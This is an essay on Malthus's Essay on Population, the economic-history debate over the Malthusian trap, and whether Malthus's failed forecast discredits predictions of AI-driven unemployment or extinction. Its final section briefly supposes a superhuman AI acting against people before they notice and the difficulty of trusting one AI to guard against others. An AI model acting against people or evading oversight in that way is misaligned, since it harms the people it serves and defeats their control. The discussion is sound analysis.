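# Malthus's Essay on Population as a precedent for forecasts about AI

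## What did Malthus argue in 1798, and what did he change later?

Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) was an English clergyman and one of the first professional economists. In 1798 he anonymously published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, a short book arguing that population tends to outgrow the food supply and that this keeps most people poor. Five more editions followed, the last in 1826, and "Malthusian" became a word for gloom about population and natural limits. Britain's population then multiplied while its people grew richer, so Malthus also became the standard example of a pessimist whom technology proved wrong. People who doubt that AI will bring mass unemployment or human extinction cite him as an earlier forecaster of disaster who sounded rigorous but was wrong. Whether the comparison is fair depends first on what he forecast, which is narrower than his reputation suggests.

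Malthus read mathematics at Cambridge, took holy orders, and was serving a poor parish at Wotton in Surrey when he wrote the *Essay on Population*. Roy Scranton, a professor of English at Notre Dame, writes in The Conversation's *Misunderstood Malthus* (2025) that food shortages and riots kept recurring in these years, and that in 1795 a London crowd mobbed George III's coach, demanding bread. The book was directly prompted by an argument between Malthus and his father, an admirer of Rousseau, about an essay by the radical writer William Godwin.

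Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) argued that the proper use of reason would end government, unequal property and marriage, and eventually disease and death. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in a revolutionary prison in 1794, had similar hopes for science and set no limit on how far it might lengthen life. Both men saw that a happy, healthy population might outgrow its food, but they thought this problem was far off. Godwin thought "myriads of centuries" might pass first, and Condorcet expected that by then people would know how to limit births. Malthus replied that the time when population outruns food "has long since arrived". Most of the book's distinctive ideas follow from this disagreement about timing.

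### The argument of 1798

Malthus started from two postulates: people need food, and sexual passion will stay roughly as strong as it is. He stated the second because Godwin had guessed that the passion would fade as minds improved. Malthus saw no sign of this in several thousand years of history. In *Malthus*, published in the London Review of Books, Steven Shapin connects this reply to a line Malthus approved of, in which Pope wrote, in effect, that we can reason only from what we know.

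Malthus argued from the postulates that population, when nothing checks it, grows faster than subsistence, the food and other necessities that keep a population at a constant size. Unchecked population grows in a geometrical ratio, by repeated multiplication (1, 2, 4, 8). Subsistence grows at best in an arithmetical ratio, by repeated addition of the same amount (1, 2, 3, 4). In his second chapter, Malthus worked this through for Britain, starting with 7 million people who had just enough to eat. He assumed that the population would double every 25 years, and that farmers would add, every 25 years, as much food as the whole island produced at the start.

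| Years from the start | Population, if nothing checks it (millions) | People the food can support (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 77 |

He then did the same calculation for the whole earth, where emigration could not relieve the shortage. The ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10 after 225 years and 4,096 to 13 after 300. In general, after *n* periods of 25 years, the ratio is 2ⁿ to *n* + 1. Four periods give 16 to 5, which is Britain's 112 to 35, and nine give the world's 512 to 10. Malthus's starting figure for Britain was too low, but the ratio does not depend on it. The first census, in 1801, found nearly 11 million people, and when Malthus adopted that number in later editions, the table ended with 176 million people and food for 55 million, which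 is still 16 to 5.

The two halves of the table rest on very unequal evidence. The 25-year doubling came from the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young. Malthus took the figure from Richard Price, a minister who wrote on life insurance and population. Malthus considered it cautious because Price also reported doubling in fifteen years in the back settlements. Godwin objected in an 1820 book that immigration explained the American growth, but immigration was small in those decades, and American censuses from 1790 onwards supported Malthus's rate.

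Malthus had no comparable evidence for food and gave no series of harvests or yields. He reasoned that doubling Britain's produce in 25 years was as much as anyone could ask, and that quadrupling it in 50 was contrary to everything known about land. He therefore assumed that produce could grow by an equal amount every 25 years, and remarked that even this was probably far beyond the truth. In an appendix of 1807, he explained that he had been generous on purpose so that his argument would not depend on disputed facts, and admitted that assuming produce could grow without end was "certainly going too far". He gave the example of a farm that, with good management, might carry four more cattle every year, and said it would be absurd to conclude that it could carry forty more every year.

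The arithmetical ratio works well enough as a concession to an opponent, because a population that keeps doubling will eventually overtake any food supply that grows by equal steps, however large the steps. But Malthus chose this limit for the sake of argument, not as an estimate of what farmers would produce. He had no evidence that food could not also grow geometrically for a century or two, which he would have needed to forecast living standards.

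No population doubles for ever, so something must be holding numbers down. Malthus called anything that does so a check. Positive checks, such as famine, disease or war, raise deaths, and preventive checks, such as late marriage, lower births. In 1798 he classed every check as misery or vice. He included late marriage because he assumed that most people who waited would not wait chastely. He put "gigantic inevitable famine", a phrase his critics remember, at the end of a list, after war and epidemics, as what follows if those have not already cut the population down.

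The checks do not work smoothly. Malthus described what he called an oscillation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Labourers are fairly comfortable, so they marry and have children, and food that fed 7 million must now feed 7.5 or 8 million.
2. More workers compete for the same work. Wages fall while the price of food rises.
3. In the distress that follows, people put off marriage and struggle to rear the children they have, and population stops growing.
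4. Labour is now cheap and plentiful, so farmers hire more of it, break new ground and manure the old. Food catches up, labourers are comfortable again, and the cycle restarts.

Malthus thought historians had missed these swings in real wages, meaning what wages can buy, because they wrote about the upper classes and because money wages often stay the same while prices change. Modern economists have formalized this mechanism as the Malthusian trap, a model in which better technology eventually raises the population but not living standards.

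Malthus then applied the same mechanism to Godwin's utopia. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that property was equal, everyone was benevolent, there was no war, and nobody had a reason to put off having children. Population would therefore grow faster than anywhere on record. Food would run short, and people would begin to guard what they had. To restore order, they would bring back private property and then marriage, so that each man was responsible for his own children. Inequality would follow, because children from large families would be born into a world that others already owned. Malthus wrote that such people had drawn a blank "in the great lottery of life". In under thirty years, the perfect society would again be divided into proprietors and labourers, like the existing one. This is the closest he came to predicting when a society would collapse, and the society was hypothetical.

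### What the later editions changed

The 1803 edition carried Malthus's name and was about four times as long as the first. In its preface he admitted that he had written the original in a hurry, from the few books he could get in the countryside, and said the new version might count as a separate work. Two of its four parts survey the checks to population in different societies, from the American Indians and the South Sea islands to Switzerland, France and England. Econlib's *In Defense of Malthus* notes that he travelled through Germany, Russia and Scandinavia for data, and was one of the first economists to do fieldwork on that scale.

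In the preface, Malthus also announced a change of principle. He now allowed for a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called it moral restraint, which meant delaying marriage for prudential reasons and remaining chaste in the meantime. Delay without chastity counted only as prudential restraint, and he classed contraception as vice. A short biography on Econlib lists contraceptives among the ways people can check population, but Malthus only recognised this practice and did not recommend it.

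Once Malthus added moral restraint to his argument, poverty was no longer inescapable. If labourers married later, they would have fewer children, fewer workers would enter the market a generation later, and employers would have to pay them more. Malthus wrote that the whole value of his plan lay in "a market rather understocked with labour", and he told the rich that they could not be in earnest about helping the poor if they would not put up with this inconvenience. He called moral restraint a strict duty, but he thought few of his readers could have less hope than he did of any sudden, great change in how people behave.

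The later editions were still harsh. Philosophy Now's *Hail Malthus* points out that the two ratios survive in every edition, and it quotes a passage from 1803 in which Malthus would refuse parish relief to a man who marries without the means to support a family. He proposed gradually abolishing the poor laws, England's system of local relief. The article also says he maintained that the ratios "remain in full force" without deliberate checks, but his preface differs slightly. In it, he wrote that the conclusions of the first essay remain in full force for readers who believe any check would be worse than the evils it relieves. He said such readers must accept that poverty has no remedy, a view he no longer held himself.

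In the 1807 appendix, Malthus complained that people took him for an enemy of population. He wrote that he was an enemy of vice and misery, and that nothing could be more desirable than rapid population growth without them. He supported vaccination against smallpox and proposed judging a government by how few of its people die before puberty. He also recalled having said that Britain might, over some centuries, come to hold two or three times as many people, all "both better fed and better clothed", though he wondered whether experience justified so much hope.

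The last chapters of the 1826 edition are about as optimistic as Malthus ever was. He judged that the evils of overpopulation had lessened over the centuries, even while people were ignorant of their cause, and he expected them to lessen further. Labour-saving processes might in time reduce the number of people in severe toil and enlarge the middle class. Returning to his comparison of life to a lottery, he wrote that it would then have "fewer blanks and more prizes". He still expected society always to consist of proprietors and labourers, and he did not think human happiness could keep pace with "the brilliant career of physical discovery", though he hoped it would share in the success. Little of this was new in 1826. Econlib describes that edition, the sixth, as largely the same as the second, apart from accumulated arguments and data.

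### Three claims, one of them a forecast

Much of the confusion about whether Malthus "was wrong" comes from running together three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One of Malthus's arguments is a calculation that population would double every 25 years and far outgrow the food supply *if* nothing checked it. His table for Britain is part of this calculation. He thought something had always checked population everywhere, so he did not expect the table's result for 1898, 112 million Britons with 77 million of them starving, to come true. The fact that it didn't is therefore no evidence against the calculation. A critic would have to show that an unchecked population would grow more slowly, or that food could keep up.

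Malthus also made a claim about how the world works, which is that checks on population are always in operation. In its barest form this is close to true by definition, since a population that grows more slowly than it could must have fewer births or more deaths than it could. Malthus saw this, and when critics told him that natural checks would always be enough to limit population, he called their point a truism, like the remark that men cannot live without food. The claim had more content in 1798, because he insisted that all the checks were misery or vice. When he later accepted moral restraint as another check, the claim became easier to defend but ruled out much less.

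Only one of Malthus's main claims in 1798 was a forecast, that the mass of people would never be much better off. He wrote that his principle was decisive against the possibility of a society whose members all live in "ease, happiness, and comparative leisure". Replying to Condorcet, he argued that the cause of periodic misery had operated through all recorded history and "will for ever continue to exist" unless human nature changes physically. He expected good and bad years to continue around a low average, with no approaching catastrophe. His calculation of how fast population and food could grow was not enough to support this forecast. Actual births would also have to keep absorbing whatever extra food farmers produced, and Malthus relied on the past for evidence that they would.

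His modern defenders are therefore right that he did not predict collapse. *Malthus Was Not Malthusian*, a journal article, denies that he flatly predicted a population crisis, and the Econlib biography says he wondered why humans do *not* die off. Scranton, in The Conversation, describes him as a reformer who favoured free national education, wider suffrage and free medical care for the poor, and who thought natural laws limit improvement without ruling it out. This description fits the later editions better than the first, and it leaves out his plan to end poor relief. Scranton then uses Malthus to support a warning that economic growth may have pushed society "to the breaking point" through climate change and other ecological damage. That may be true, but Scranton means a limit that humanity is reaching now, after two centuries of growth, whereas Malthus thought people had always lived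 at theirs. Malthus did still make a forecast, and within a century British living standards had proved it wrong, by a margin that even his milder version of 1826 did not anticipate.

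## Was he right about the past, and how did the world escape?

Malthus based his forecast of lasting poverty on the past, and many economic historians think he was roughly right about the past, at least until about the time he wrote. The best-known modern defence of this view is *A Farewell to Alms* (2006 draft, published 2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark. He argued that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. In his view, people were still in the Malthusian trap despite all they had invented in between.

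### How the trap works

In Clark's model, births rise with income, deaths fall with income, and income falls as population grows (Szostak 2008, *Review of A Farewell to Alms*). Income falls because the amount of land is fixed. In Clark's example, a man alone on fifty acres lets his cattle fend for themselves. With more workers, he can keep milk cows, then plough, then grow vegetables. Total output rises each time, but each extra worker adds less than the one before.

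At some income, births just equal deaths. Clark calls this the subsistence income. Above it population grows and pushes income down, and below it population shrinks and income recovers. (In the 2006 draft, custom alone sets the birth rate and only deaths respond to income, but the result is the same.)

A simple formula shows what happens to an invention in such a world. Let income per head be

*y* = *A*/√*N*

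where *A* is the level of technology and *N* is population. The square root is just a convenient way of making income fall as numbers rise. Suppose that *A*, *N* and the subsistence income all start at 1, and that an invention then doubles *A*.

| Stage | Technology (*A*) | Population (*N*) | Income per head (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Just after it | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
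| Population has doubled | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Population has tripled | 2 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Population has quadrupled | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |

Income per person doubles at first. This is above subsistence, so the population grows until there are four times as many people, each as poor as before.

When technology and population both keep changing, the formula gives a rule for growth rates, written *g*:

*g*ᵧ = *g*ₐ − ½*g*ₙ

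Income per head rises only when total output grows faster than population, which means technology must improve more than half as fast as population grows. This rule holds whether food grows arithmetically or geometrically. Clark puts technological progress before 1800 at well below 0.1 percent a year. Even 0.1 percent a year is geometrical growth, but population growth of 0.2 percent a year cancels it. Refuting Malthus therefore requires showing that food can grow faster than population, not just that it can grow geometrically.

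Strangely, the model implies that war and dirt make the survivors richer, because they raise the death rate at any given income, and that public granaries make people poorer. Clark suggested that the English were better off than the Japanese partly because they were less clean. When the economist Bryan Caplan criticised this part of the argument, Clark answered in *Clark Replies* that higher mortality would raise incomes in the long run even if its cause also damaged production, and that most causes did not. The first claim follows from the formula, since a lower *A* reduces the population but leaves the subsistence income unchanged. Whether real societies behaved this way is an empirical question.

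### Clark's evidence

England has unusually good records of wages and prices, and Clark used them to estimate real wages from 1209 onwards. In 39 of the 60 decades between 1200 and 1800, farm workers earned more than they did in 1800. They did best between 1400 and 1549, after the Black Death and later plagues had halved the population. A farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400, but only nine in 1650, when the population had recovered. Two pounds a day would keep a labourer fit for work, so neither wage meant starvation, and Clark's subsistence income can be well above what a person needs to stay alive.

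Clark's comparisons with earlier societies are rougher. A labourer's daily wage bought about 15 pounds of wheat in Babylonia around 1700 BC, 30 in Athens in 408 BC, and 11 on an English farm in the late eighteenth century. There are no wages for the Stone Age, so he used modern foragers and simple farming peoples as stand-ins. The median group ate about 2,340 kilocalories per person per day, while the families of English farm labourers in the 1790s ate about 1,500. Men in the median foraging group were 165 cm tall, compared with his estimate of 164 cm for men worldwide in 1800.

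Modern foragers may not live as people did in the Stone Age. The English survey covered poorer families, so the calorie comparison sets them against whole societies elsewhere. The comparison also fits badly with Clark's finding that English labourers spent over 40 percent of their food money on things like meat, butter, beer, sugar and tea, which he points out very poor people do not buy.

Other historians doubt that incomes were flat. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, cites estimates that put Roman incomes at more than twice a bare minimum and English incomes in 1688 at about three and a half times. Clark could accept both, since he does not claim that people lived at the bare minimum. Persson's argument about cities is harder to answer. Townspeople do not grow food, so if the urban share of a population rises from 5 to 20 percent, each farm worker must produce much more. Using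 plausible assumptions about medieval Europe, he calculates that farm output per worker would have had to triple.

In *Clark's Malthus delusion*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) object that Clark works from daily wages and assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year. They build their own estimates from farm output and find that the economy was slowly becoming richer. *The Malthusian Trap*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the rise in English output per head between 1250 and 1650 at 27 percent, or about 0.06 percent a year. If figures like these are right, Clark exaggerates when he says there was no progress, but people at the time would hardly have noticed any.

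### How tight was the trap?

If the trap held, places with better technology should have had more people but no more income. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Dense populations may themselves produce more inventions, so they used the date when farming began in each region as a proxy for its later technology. They predicted that date from the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that lived there in prehistory, which later population could not have affected.

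Regions with an early start in farming or better land had much denser populations. The effects on income were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence for Malthus's view of the past, but it is weaker on income than on population. Few countries have income figures for these centuries, so Ashraf and Galor could not repeat the prehistoric test for income and could easily have missed a modest effect.

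The mechanism is harder to find within England. Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, confirm that real wages had no lasting upward trend until the end of the eighteenth century. But they find no positive check (deaths rising when wages fell), and they find that the preventive check (births falling when wages fell) broke down in the mid-seventeenth century. Wages therefore stayed flat for over a century while governing neither births nor deaths. Persson adds that Clark's own tests on English data gave weak results. Births rose with income, but not significantly, and deaths, if anything, rose too.

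One explanation is that the pull back to subsistence was very weak. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that doubling real incomes in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to recover half its losses.

With a pull this weak, even slow progress can keep people above subsistence indefinitely. Persson and the economist Peter Skott showed this in a model from the 1980s, and the growth rule above gives the same result. If technology keeps improving, population growth settles at the rate that cancels the improvement's effect on income, and population can keep growing only if income stays above subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity grew by about 2 percent per decade after 1600, and that the drag from population was 0.7, where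 the formula above has ½. At those values, population growth of about 3 percent per decade would hold wages level. Combined with their estimate of how population responded to income, this suggests that wages in a "trapped" society could stay roughly 40 to 90 percent above subsistence.

Marriage customs could also raise living standards. In northwestern Europe, women typically married in their mid-twenties, and between 10 and 25 percent never married. Voigtländer and Voth argue in *Malthusian Dynamism* that late marriage and high death rates let European incomes rise for long periods while the Malthusian mechanism was still working. They trace both to the Black Death.

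Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, argues in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025) that a new crop technique, more trade or more draught animals creates "headroom", and that pre-modern populations grew so slowly that filling it could take centuries. By then another improvement had often arrived. He notes that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which would be odd if societies had usually been at their limit. He also thinks food is too narrow a measure, because two societies may eat equally well while only one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct.

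I think Devereaux's account and Ashraf and Galor's can both be right, because they cover different lengths of time. Over thousands of years, population growth absorbed most of the gains from better technology. But for a few centuries, which is as long as most states last, people could live well above subsistence, and their living standards depended a good deal on how their society worked.

### How output outgrew population

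By the LessWrong essay's definition, a society has escaped when its population rises for a long time while incomes hold steady or rise. Europe escaped after 1750, with Britain and the Netherlands probably ahead of the rest. Britain's population roughly tripled between 1750 and 1850. Real wages lagged for some decades, but by Clark's estimates they rose steadily from the 1820s.

The turning point in technology came earlier, in about 1600, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. They plotted English wages against population and found that both were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300. Wages had risen when plague reduced the number of workers, then fallen back along the same curve as the population recovered. During the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which could only happen if workers were becoming more productive. They find no productivity growth before 1600,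 growth of 2 percent per decade from then until 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

Population growth lowered wages less in early nineteenth-century Britain than it had before, because production depended less on land. Earlier economies got most of their energy from wood and from fodder for animals, both of which need land, whereas steam engines ran on coal. Without this change, productivity growth of 5 percent per decade would not have been enough to keep wages level. Britain's population was growing by about 1.3 percent a year. If each 1 percent increase had still lowered wages by 0.7 percent, productivity would have had to grow by about 0.9 percent a year to offset it, and it was growing by only about 0.5 percent. When Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that land mattered as much as ever, they needed productivity growth of 19 percent per decade to explain the wages. Allowing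 for capital and for the shrinking role of land reduced this to 5 percent.

It is much less clear why any of this happened in England. Clark's answer starts with 2,250 wills, mostly from Suffolk, that men made between 1585 and 1638. Those who left less than £10 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had nearly four. More of the rich men's children lived, though they did not have many more births. There were not enough good positions for all of these children, so many had to move down in society. Men with more than £500 made up about 8 percent of one generation in Suffolk, and their sons made up 13 percent of the next. Clark believes these sons carried habits of thrift, hard work and learning into the rest of society, "at the least culturally, perhaps even genetically". He points to falling interest and murder rates, longer working hours and wider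 literacy as signs of the change.

Few reviewers accepted this. Floud (2008) judged it "not proven". He complained that Clark cites no biological research, and pointed out that ideas can spread through a society without genes. Szostak asked why children who had fallen in social status would keep their parents' values, and why other peaceful farming societies did not change in the same way. Robert Allen (2008), in *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, examined six of the book's main claims, including unchanging living standards and the biological spread of middle-class values, and found the evidence for all six questionable.

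Clark defended his reading of history against four more reviewers in *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history*. One of them, Deirdre McCloskey, had accused him of reviving social Darwinism. But he had already called the wills "suggestive rather than conclusive" in his draft, because they follow only one generation, and men who got rich by luck would have had no useful habits to pass on. He also called his account of why England came first "just a speculation". The wills are good evidence that richer men left more surviving children, but they don't show that the children kept their fathers' habits or that those habits caused the Industrial Revolution.

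### Why population did not catch up

The world escaped because technology improved faster and because people stopped having more surviving children as they grew richer. Without the second change, population growth would eventually have offset the gains from technology, and incomes would have levelled off, though at a higher level than before. With the square-root formula, technology that improves by 1 percent a year stops raising incomes once population grows by 2 percent a year, and the American settler population Malthus wrote about grew faster than that.

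The demographic transition prevented this. Death rates fell first, so population grew quickly, and then birth rates fell too. In England, the upper classes began having fewer children before everyone else. Devereaux notes that the same sequence has since occurred in nearly every society that has become richer and better educated, often faster in those that started later. Higher incomes became associated with fewer births, whereas the Malthusian trap requires higher incomes to lead to more births.

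Economists disagree about why birth rates fell. One theory, which Oded Galor helped to develop, is that rapid technological change made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Persson reports that Clark does not think the historical record supports this. Persson has doubts too, because skilled workers already earned much more than unskilled ones before industrialisation. Whatever the cause, moral restraint played little part, since couples mostly limited births within marriage, largely by methods Malthus called vice.

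### How well did Malthus's figures do?

Neither Clark nor his critics extend Malthus's food series to the present, but the arithmetic is simple. Malthus used 1 billion as an illustrative starting figure for world population. From that start, his series allows food for 10 billion people by 2023, 225 years after the Essay. The actual population was about 8 billion, so the world has not clearly exceeded his limit. But the result depends on the starting figure. Clark puts world population in 1800 at 770 million, which would lower the limit to 7.7 billion, slightly below the actual population.

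Population is only an indirect measure of food output. Devereaux says that farmers can already grow enough for 10.5 billion people, which is close to Malthus's 10 billion. Devereaux gives no source, and the figure describes what farmers could grow, not what people eat. It still suggests that total food output is near the top of the range Malthus allowed, or a little above it.

Food production did not grow in the equal steps Malthus assumed. It grew more slowly than his series at first and faster later. World population rose from 6 billion in 1999 to 8 billion in 2022, so farmers fed 2 billion more people in less than one of his 25-year periods, twice the increase he allowed. If his ceiling held, it was because people started having fewer children, not because food ran out.

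His forecast of lasting poverty was much less accurate. Clark estimates that people in the richest countries now live 10 to 20 times better than the world average in 1800. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century lived in what we would now call extreme poverty, but fewer than 10 percent do today. The escape took much longer in some places than in others. In 2000, by Clark's figures, more than 700 million people still lived in countries with lower average incomes than England had before 1800. He thinks modern medicine is partly responsible, because vaccines and antibiotics let populations keep growing at incomes that would once have stopped their growth.

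## How do AI optimists use Malthus, and does the comparison hold?

People who doubt forecasts of AI disaster often point out that earlier forecasts of disaster failed. Their reasoning, the argument from failed pessimism, runs roughly as follows:

1. Malthus, and others after him, made dire forecasts that seemed well supported, and the forecasts were wrong.
2. Forecasts that AI will bring mass unemployment or human extinction are of the same kind.
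3. When forecasts of one kind keep failing, the next one deserves little belief.
4. So forecasts of AI disaster deserve little belief.

Most of the dispute is about what "the same kind" means. The argument is weak if the phrase only means that the forecasts are gloomy, because gloomy forecasts may have nothing else in common. It is much stronger if AI forecasters are repeating a particular mistake.

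### Malthus or Ehrlich?

Many writers who make the comparison cite Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026, instead of Malthus. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," as quoted in First Things' *Paul Ehrlich, False Prophet*. He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did. Those famines did not happen, and world population has since grown from 3.5 billion to over 8 billion.

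Archie McKenzie compared Paul Ehrlich with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI, the most likely result is that everyone dies. McKenzie calls both men fatalists. He complains that Ehrlich admitted only to getting his dates wrong, and expects that Yudkowsky will never admit to being wrong. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) groups predictions of AI doom with Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer simulation to forecast collapse. Recht says that in each case people saw something growing exponentially and concluded that it would end in disaster.

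Other writers use the argument against forecasts of unemployment. Partridge (2026), who chairs a New Zealand think tank, lists Ehrlich among many failed forecasters, along with Jeremy Rifkin, whose 1995 book *The End of Work* predicted that automation would leave most of the world's workers without jobs within a generation. US employment rose from 124 million in 1995 to 158 million in early 2020. The R Street Institute quotes newspaper headlines from 2015 and 2016 about robots taking everyone's jobs, and none of those predictions came true.

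Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that in late 2023 the "doomers" switched from predicting job losses to predicting extinction, after the job losses failed to appear. This chronology is wrong, because Yudkowsky's warnings of extinction are much older. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, they helped inspire the founders of today's AI labs.

Ehrlich suits the comparison better than Malthus does. Ehrlich forecast a sudden catastrophe within a stated time, as some AI forecasters do, whereas Malthus expected most people to stay about as poor as they had always been. Malthus's failed forecast is a warning to people who expect the future to resemble the past, including some AI optimists. Writers on technology may also mention Malthus for other reasons. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, for example, uses him to describe the limits that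 people lived under before industrialisation.

### Deutsch on future knowledge

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, offers a philosophical reason why such forecasts fail. Eliason's notes on Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* list Malthus and Ehrlich as pessimistic prophets whose predictions failed. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Horgan that worries about overpopulation and resource depletion are "fundamentally flawed".

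In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch told Walker that the future of civilisation depends on what people will discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery in detail without already having made it. Someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could be a source of energy. Deutsch accepts predictions that rest on a good explanation of how something works, and calls the rest prophecy. Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes prophecy as based on "the inability to imagine future knowledge". On this view Malthus was prophesying, since he could not know what farmers and engineers would discover.

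In that interview, Deutsch rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Deutsch accepts such figures only where a good explanation supplies them, as it does for asteroids from the asteroid belt. He did not discuss AI in the interview, but some of his readers have applied the argument to it. They say that people who expect AI doom extrapolate the growth of AI and today's unsolved safety problems, and forget what researchers will learn in the meantime.

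This is a good objection to anyone who is certain of either doom or safety, because nobody can foresee whether researchers will learn to control a superhuman AI before somebody builds one. Deutsch says that someone in 1900 who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have predicted that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. That comforting forecast would have failed because the forecaster could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. Deutsch's optimism is also more modest than it sounds. He holds that the right knowledge would solve any problem that the laws of physics allow people to solve, but Eliason's notes are explicit that this does not mean people *will* solve it.

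### Drum's reversal

Kevin Drum used Malthus against the optimists in Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus*. He was annoyed by people who argued that workers would do fine in the digital revolution because they had ended up doing fine in the industrial one. Drum pointed out that Malthus had history on his side too. The mouldboard plough and the printing press had not made life better for long, so in 1798 a Malthusian could reasonably scoff at the idea that new machines would. Malthus was right about all of history up to his own time, but he did not foresee that the Industrial Revolution would break the pattern. Drum concluded that the record of past technology is "the beginning of the argument", and that people still have to work out which inventions are different.

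The claim that Malthus was "right about all of history" is too strong, given the evidence that incomes rose slowly before 1800 and could stay above subsistence for centuries. But Drum's argument only requires that nothing like modern growth had happened before, which is true. His version also fits Malthus's reasoning better than the optimists' version does, because Malthus based his forecast on the past. Messer also reasons from the past when he writes that every earlier technological revolution created more jobs than it destroyed.

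Optimists can reply that people often announce breaks with the past that rarely happen. In 1964, thirty-five intellectuals sent President Johnson a memorandum saying that automated machinery would soon make work obsolete. Partridge notes that US unemployment was 3.5 percent five years later. He also argues that human wants have no limit, so when a machine frees people from one kind of work, employers hire them to satisfy some other want. He sees nothing in the economics of AI to change this.

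Drum's argument, however, is about machines that could also do the new work. He says in a postscript that all of it depends on machines becoming roughly as intelligent as people fairly soon, and that anyone who doubts this is debating a different question. Low unemployment today can't show whether he is right, because today's machines still leave plenty for people to do. Partridge himself mentions that working horses never recovered. Britain had more than a million at their peak and almost none within a generation. He thinks people are different because they can retrain, but retraining only helps if there is some work left that machines can't do as cheaply.

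### When technology is the danger

The comparison is also weak because technology plays a different role in the two cases. Better technology helped people escape the danger that Malthus described, so each improvement in farming made his forecast look worse. In forecasts of AI extinction, the technology itself kills people, so each improvement in AI brings the system that Yudkowsky fears a little closer.

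Recht points to another difference, although he is mocking the forecasters. He calls their scenarios "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies are spending trillions of dollars trying to build, whereas nobody was trying to bring about the famines Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right about what the companies want, AI forecasters have a better reason than Ehrlich had to expect what they describe, or at least the powerful AI in the first half of the story.

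The optimists' best answer is that AI may also supply the defences. Deutsch makes a general form of this argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial technologies, and black beads are technologies that destroy civilisation. Bostrom argues that people who keep drawing will eventually pull out a black one. Deutsch objects that every white bead reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge protects people even from dangers they have not yet discovered. A few people may work on destroying civilisation, but many more can work on stopping them. He adds that a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved many past civilisations, and that too much science has never destroyed one.

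That record covers only a few centuries of modern science, and the defence also has to arrive in time. The danger Malthus described was slow, so people had generations to improve farming. Unmitigated Risk's *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Rhymes*, which compares fears about AI and jobs with the famine fears of the 1960s, admits that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies but expects markets to adapt faster too. This is plausible for jobs, where employers and workers can adjust as they go. Faster markets are less reassuring if an AI might act against people before they notice.

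Deutsch accepts that defences can come too late. He told Walker that an asteroid could approach from an unexpected direction when people have no spacecraft ready to deflect it, and that people are not doing enough about artificial pandemics. AI poses an extra difficulty. People could rely on one AI system to guard against others only if they could trust it, which requires solving the original problem of how to build a trustworthy AI.

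### How much do past failures prove?

Suppose that AI forecasts do belong with the failed ones. There is a simple way to see how much a run of failures should count for. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a contemporary of Malthus, gave a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

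(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule starts by treating every underlying rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. If ten dire forecasts have all failed, *s* is 0 and *n* is 10, so the next has a 1 in 12 chance of coming true, or about 8 percent. After a hundred failures, the chance is 1 in 102, or about 1 percent.

The 1 in 12 figure is not a sound estimate of the danger from AI, because the rule gives every dire forecast a 1 in 2 chance when there is no record at all, which is far too high for human extinction. An optimist can fairly start much lower, but only by relying on some other reason to think extinction unlikely, and the ten failed forecasts add little to that reason. A small chance of disaster also doesn't justify every precaution. McKenzie links Ehrlich's ideas to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and argues that holding back AI would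 lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could have saved.

The count of failed forecasts is also less reliable than it looks, because the people who compile the lists are looking for failures. Deutsch remembers critics vilifying a book that asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and the country collapsed in 1991. Other dangers receded partly because people acted. Palladium includes pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived, but also says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s.

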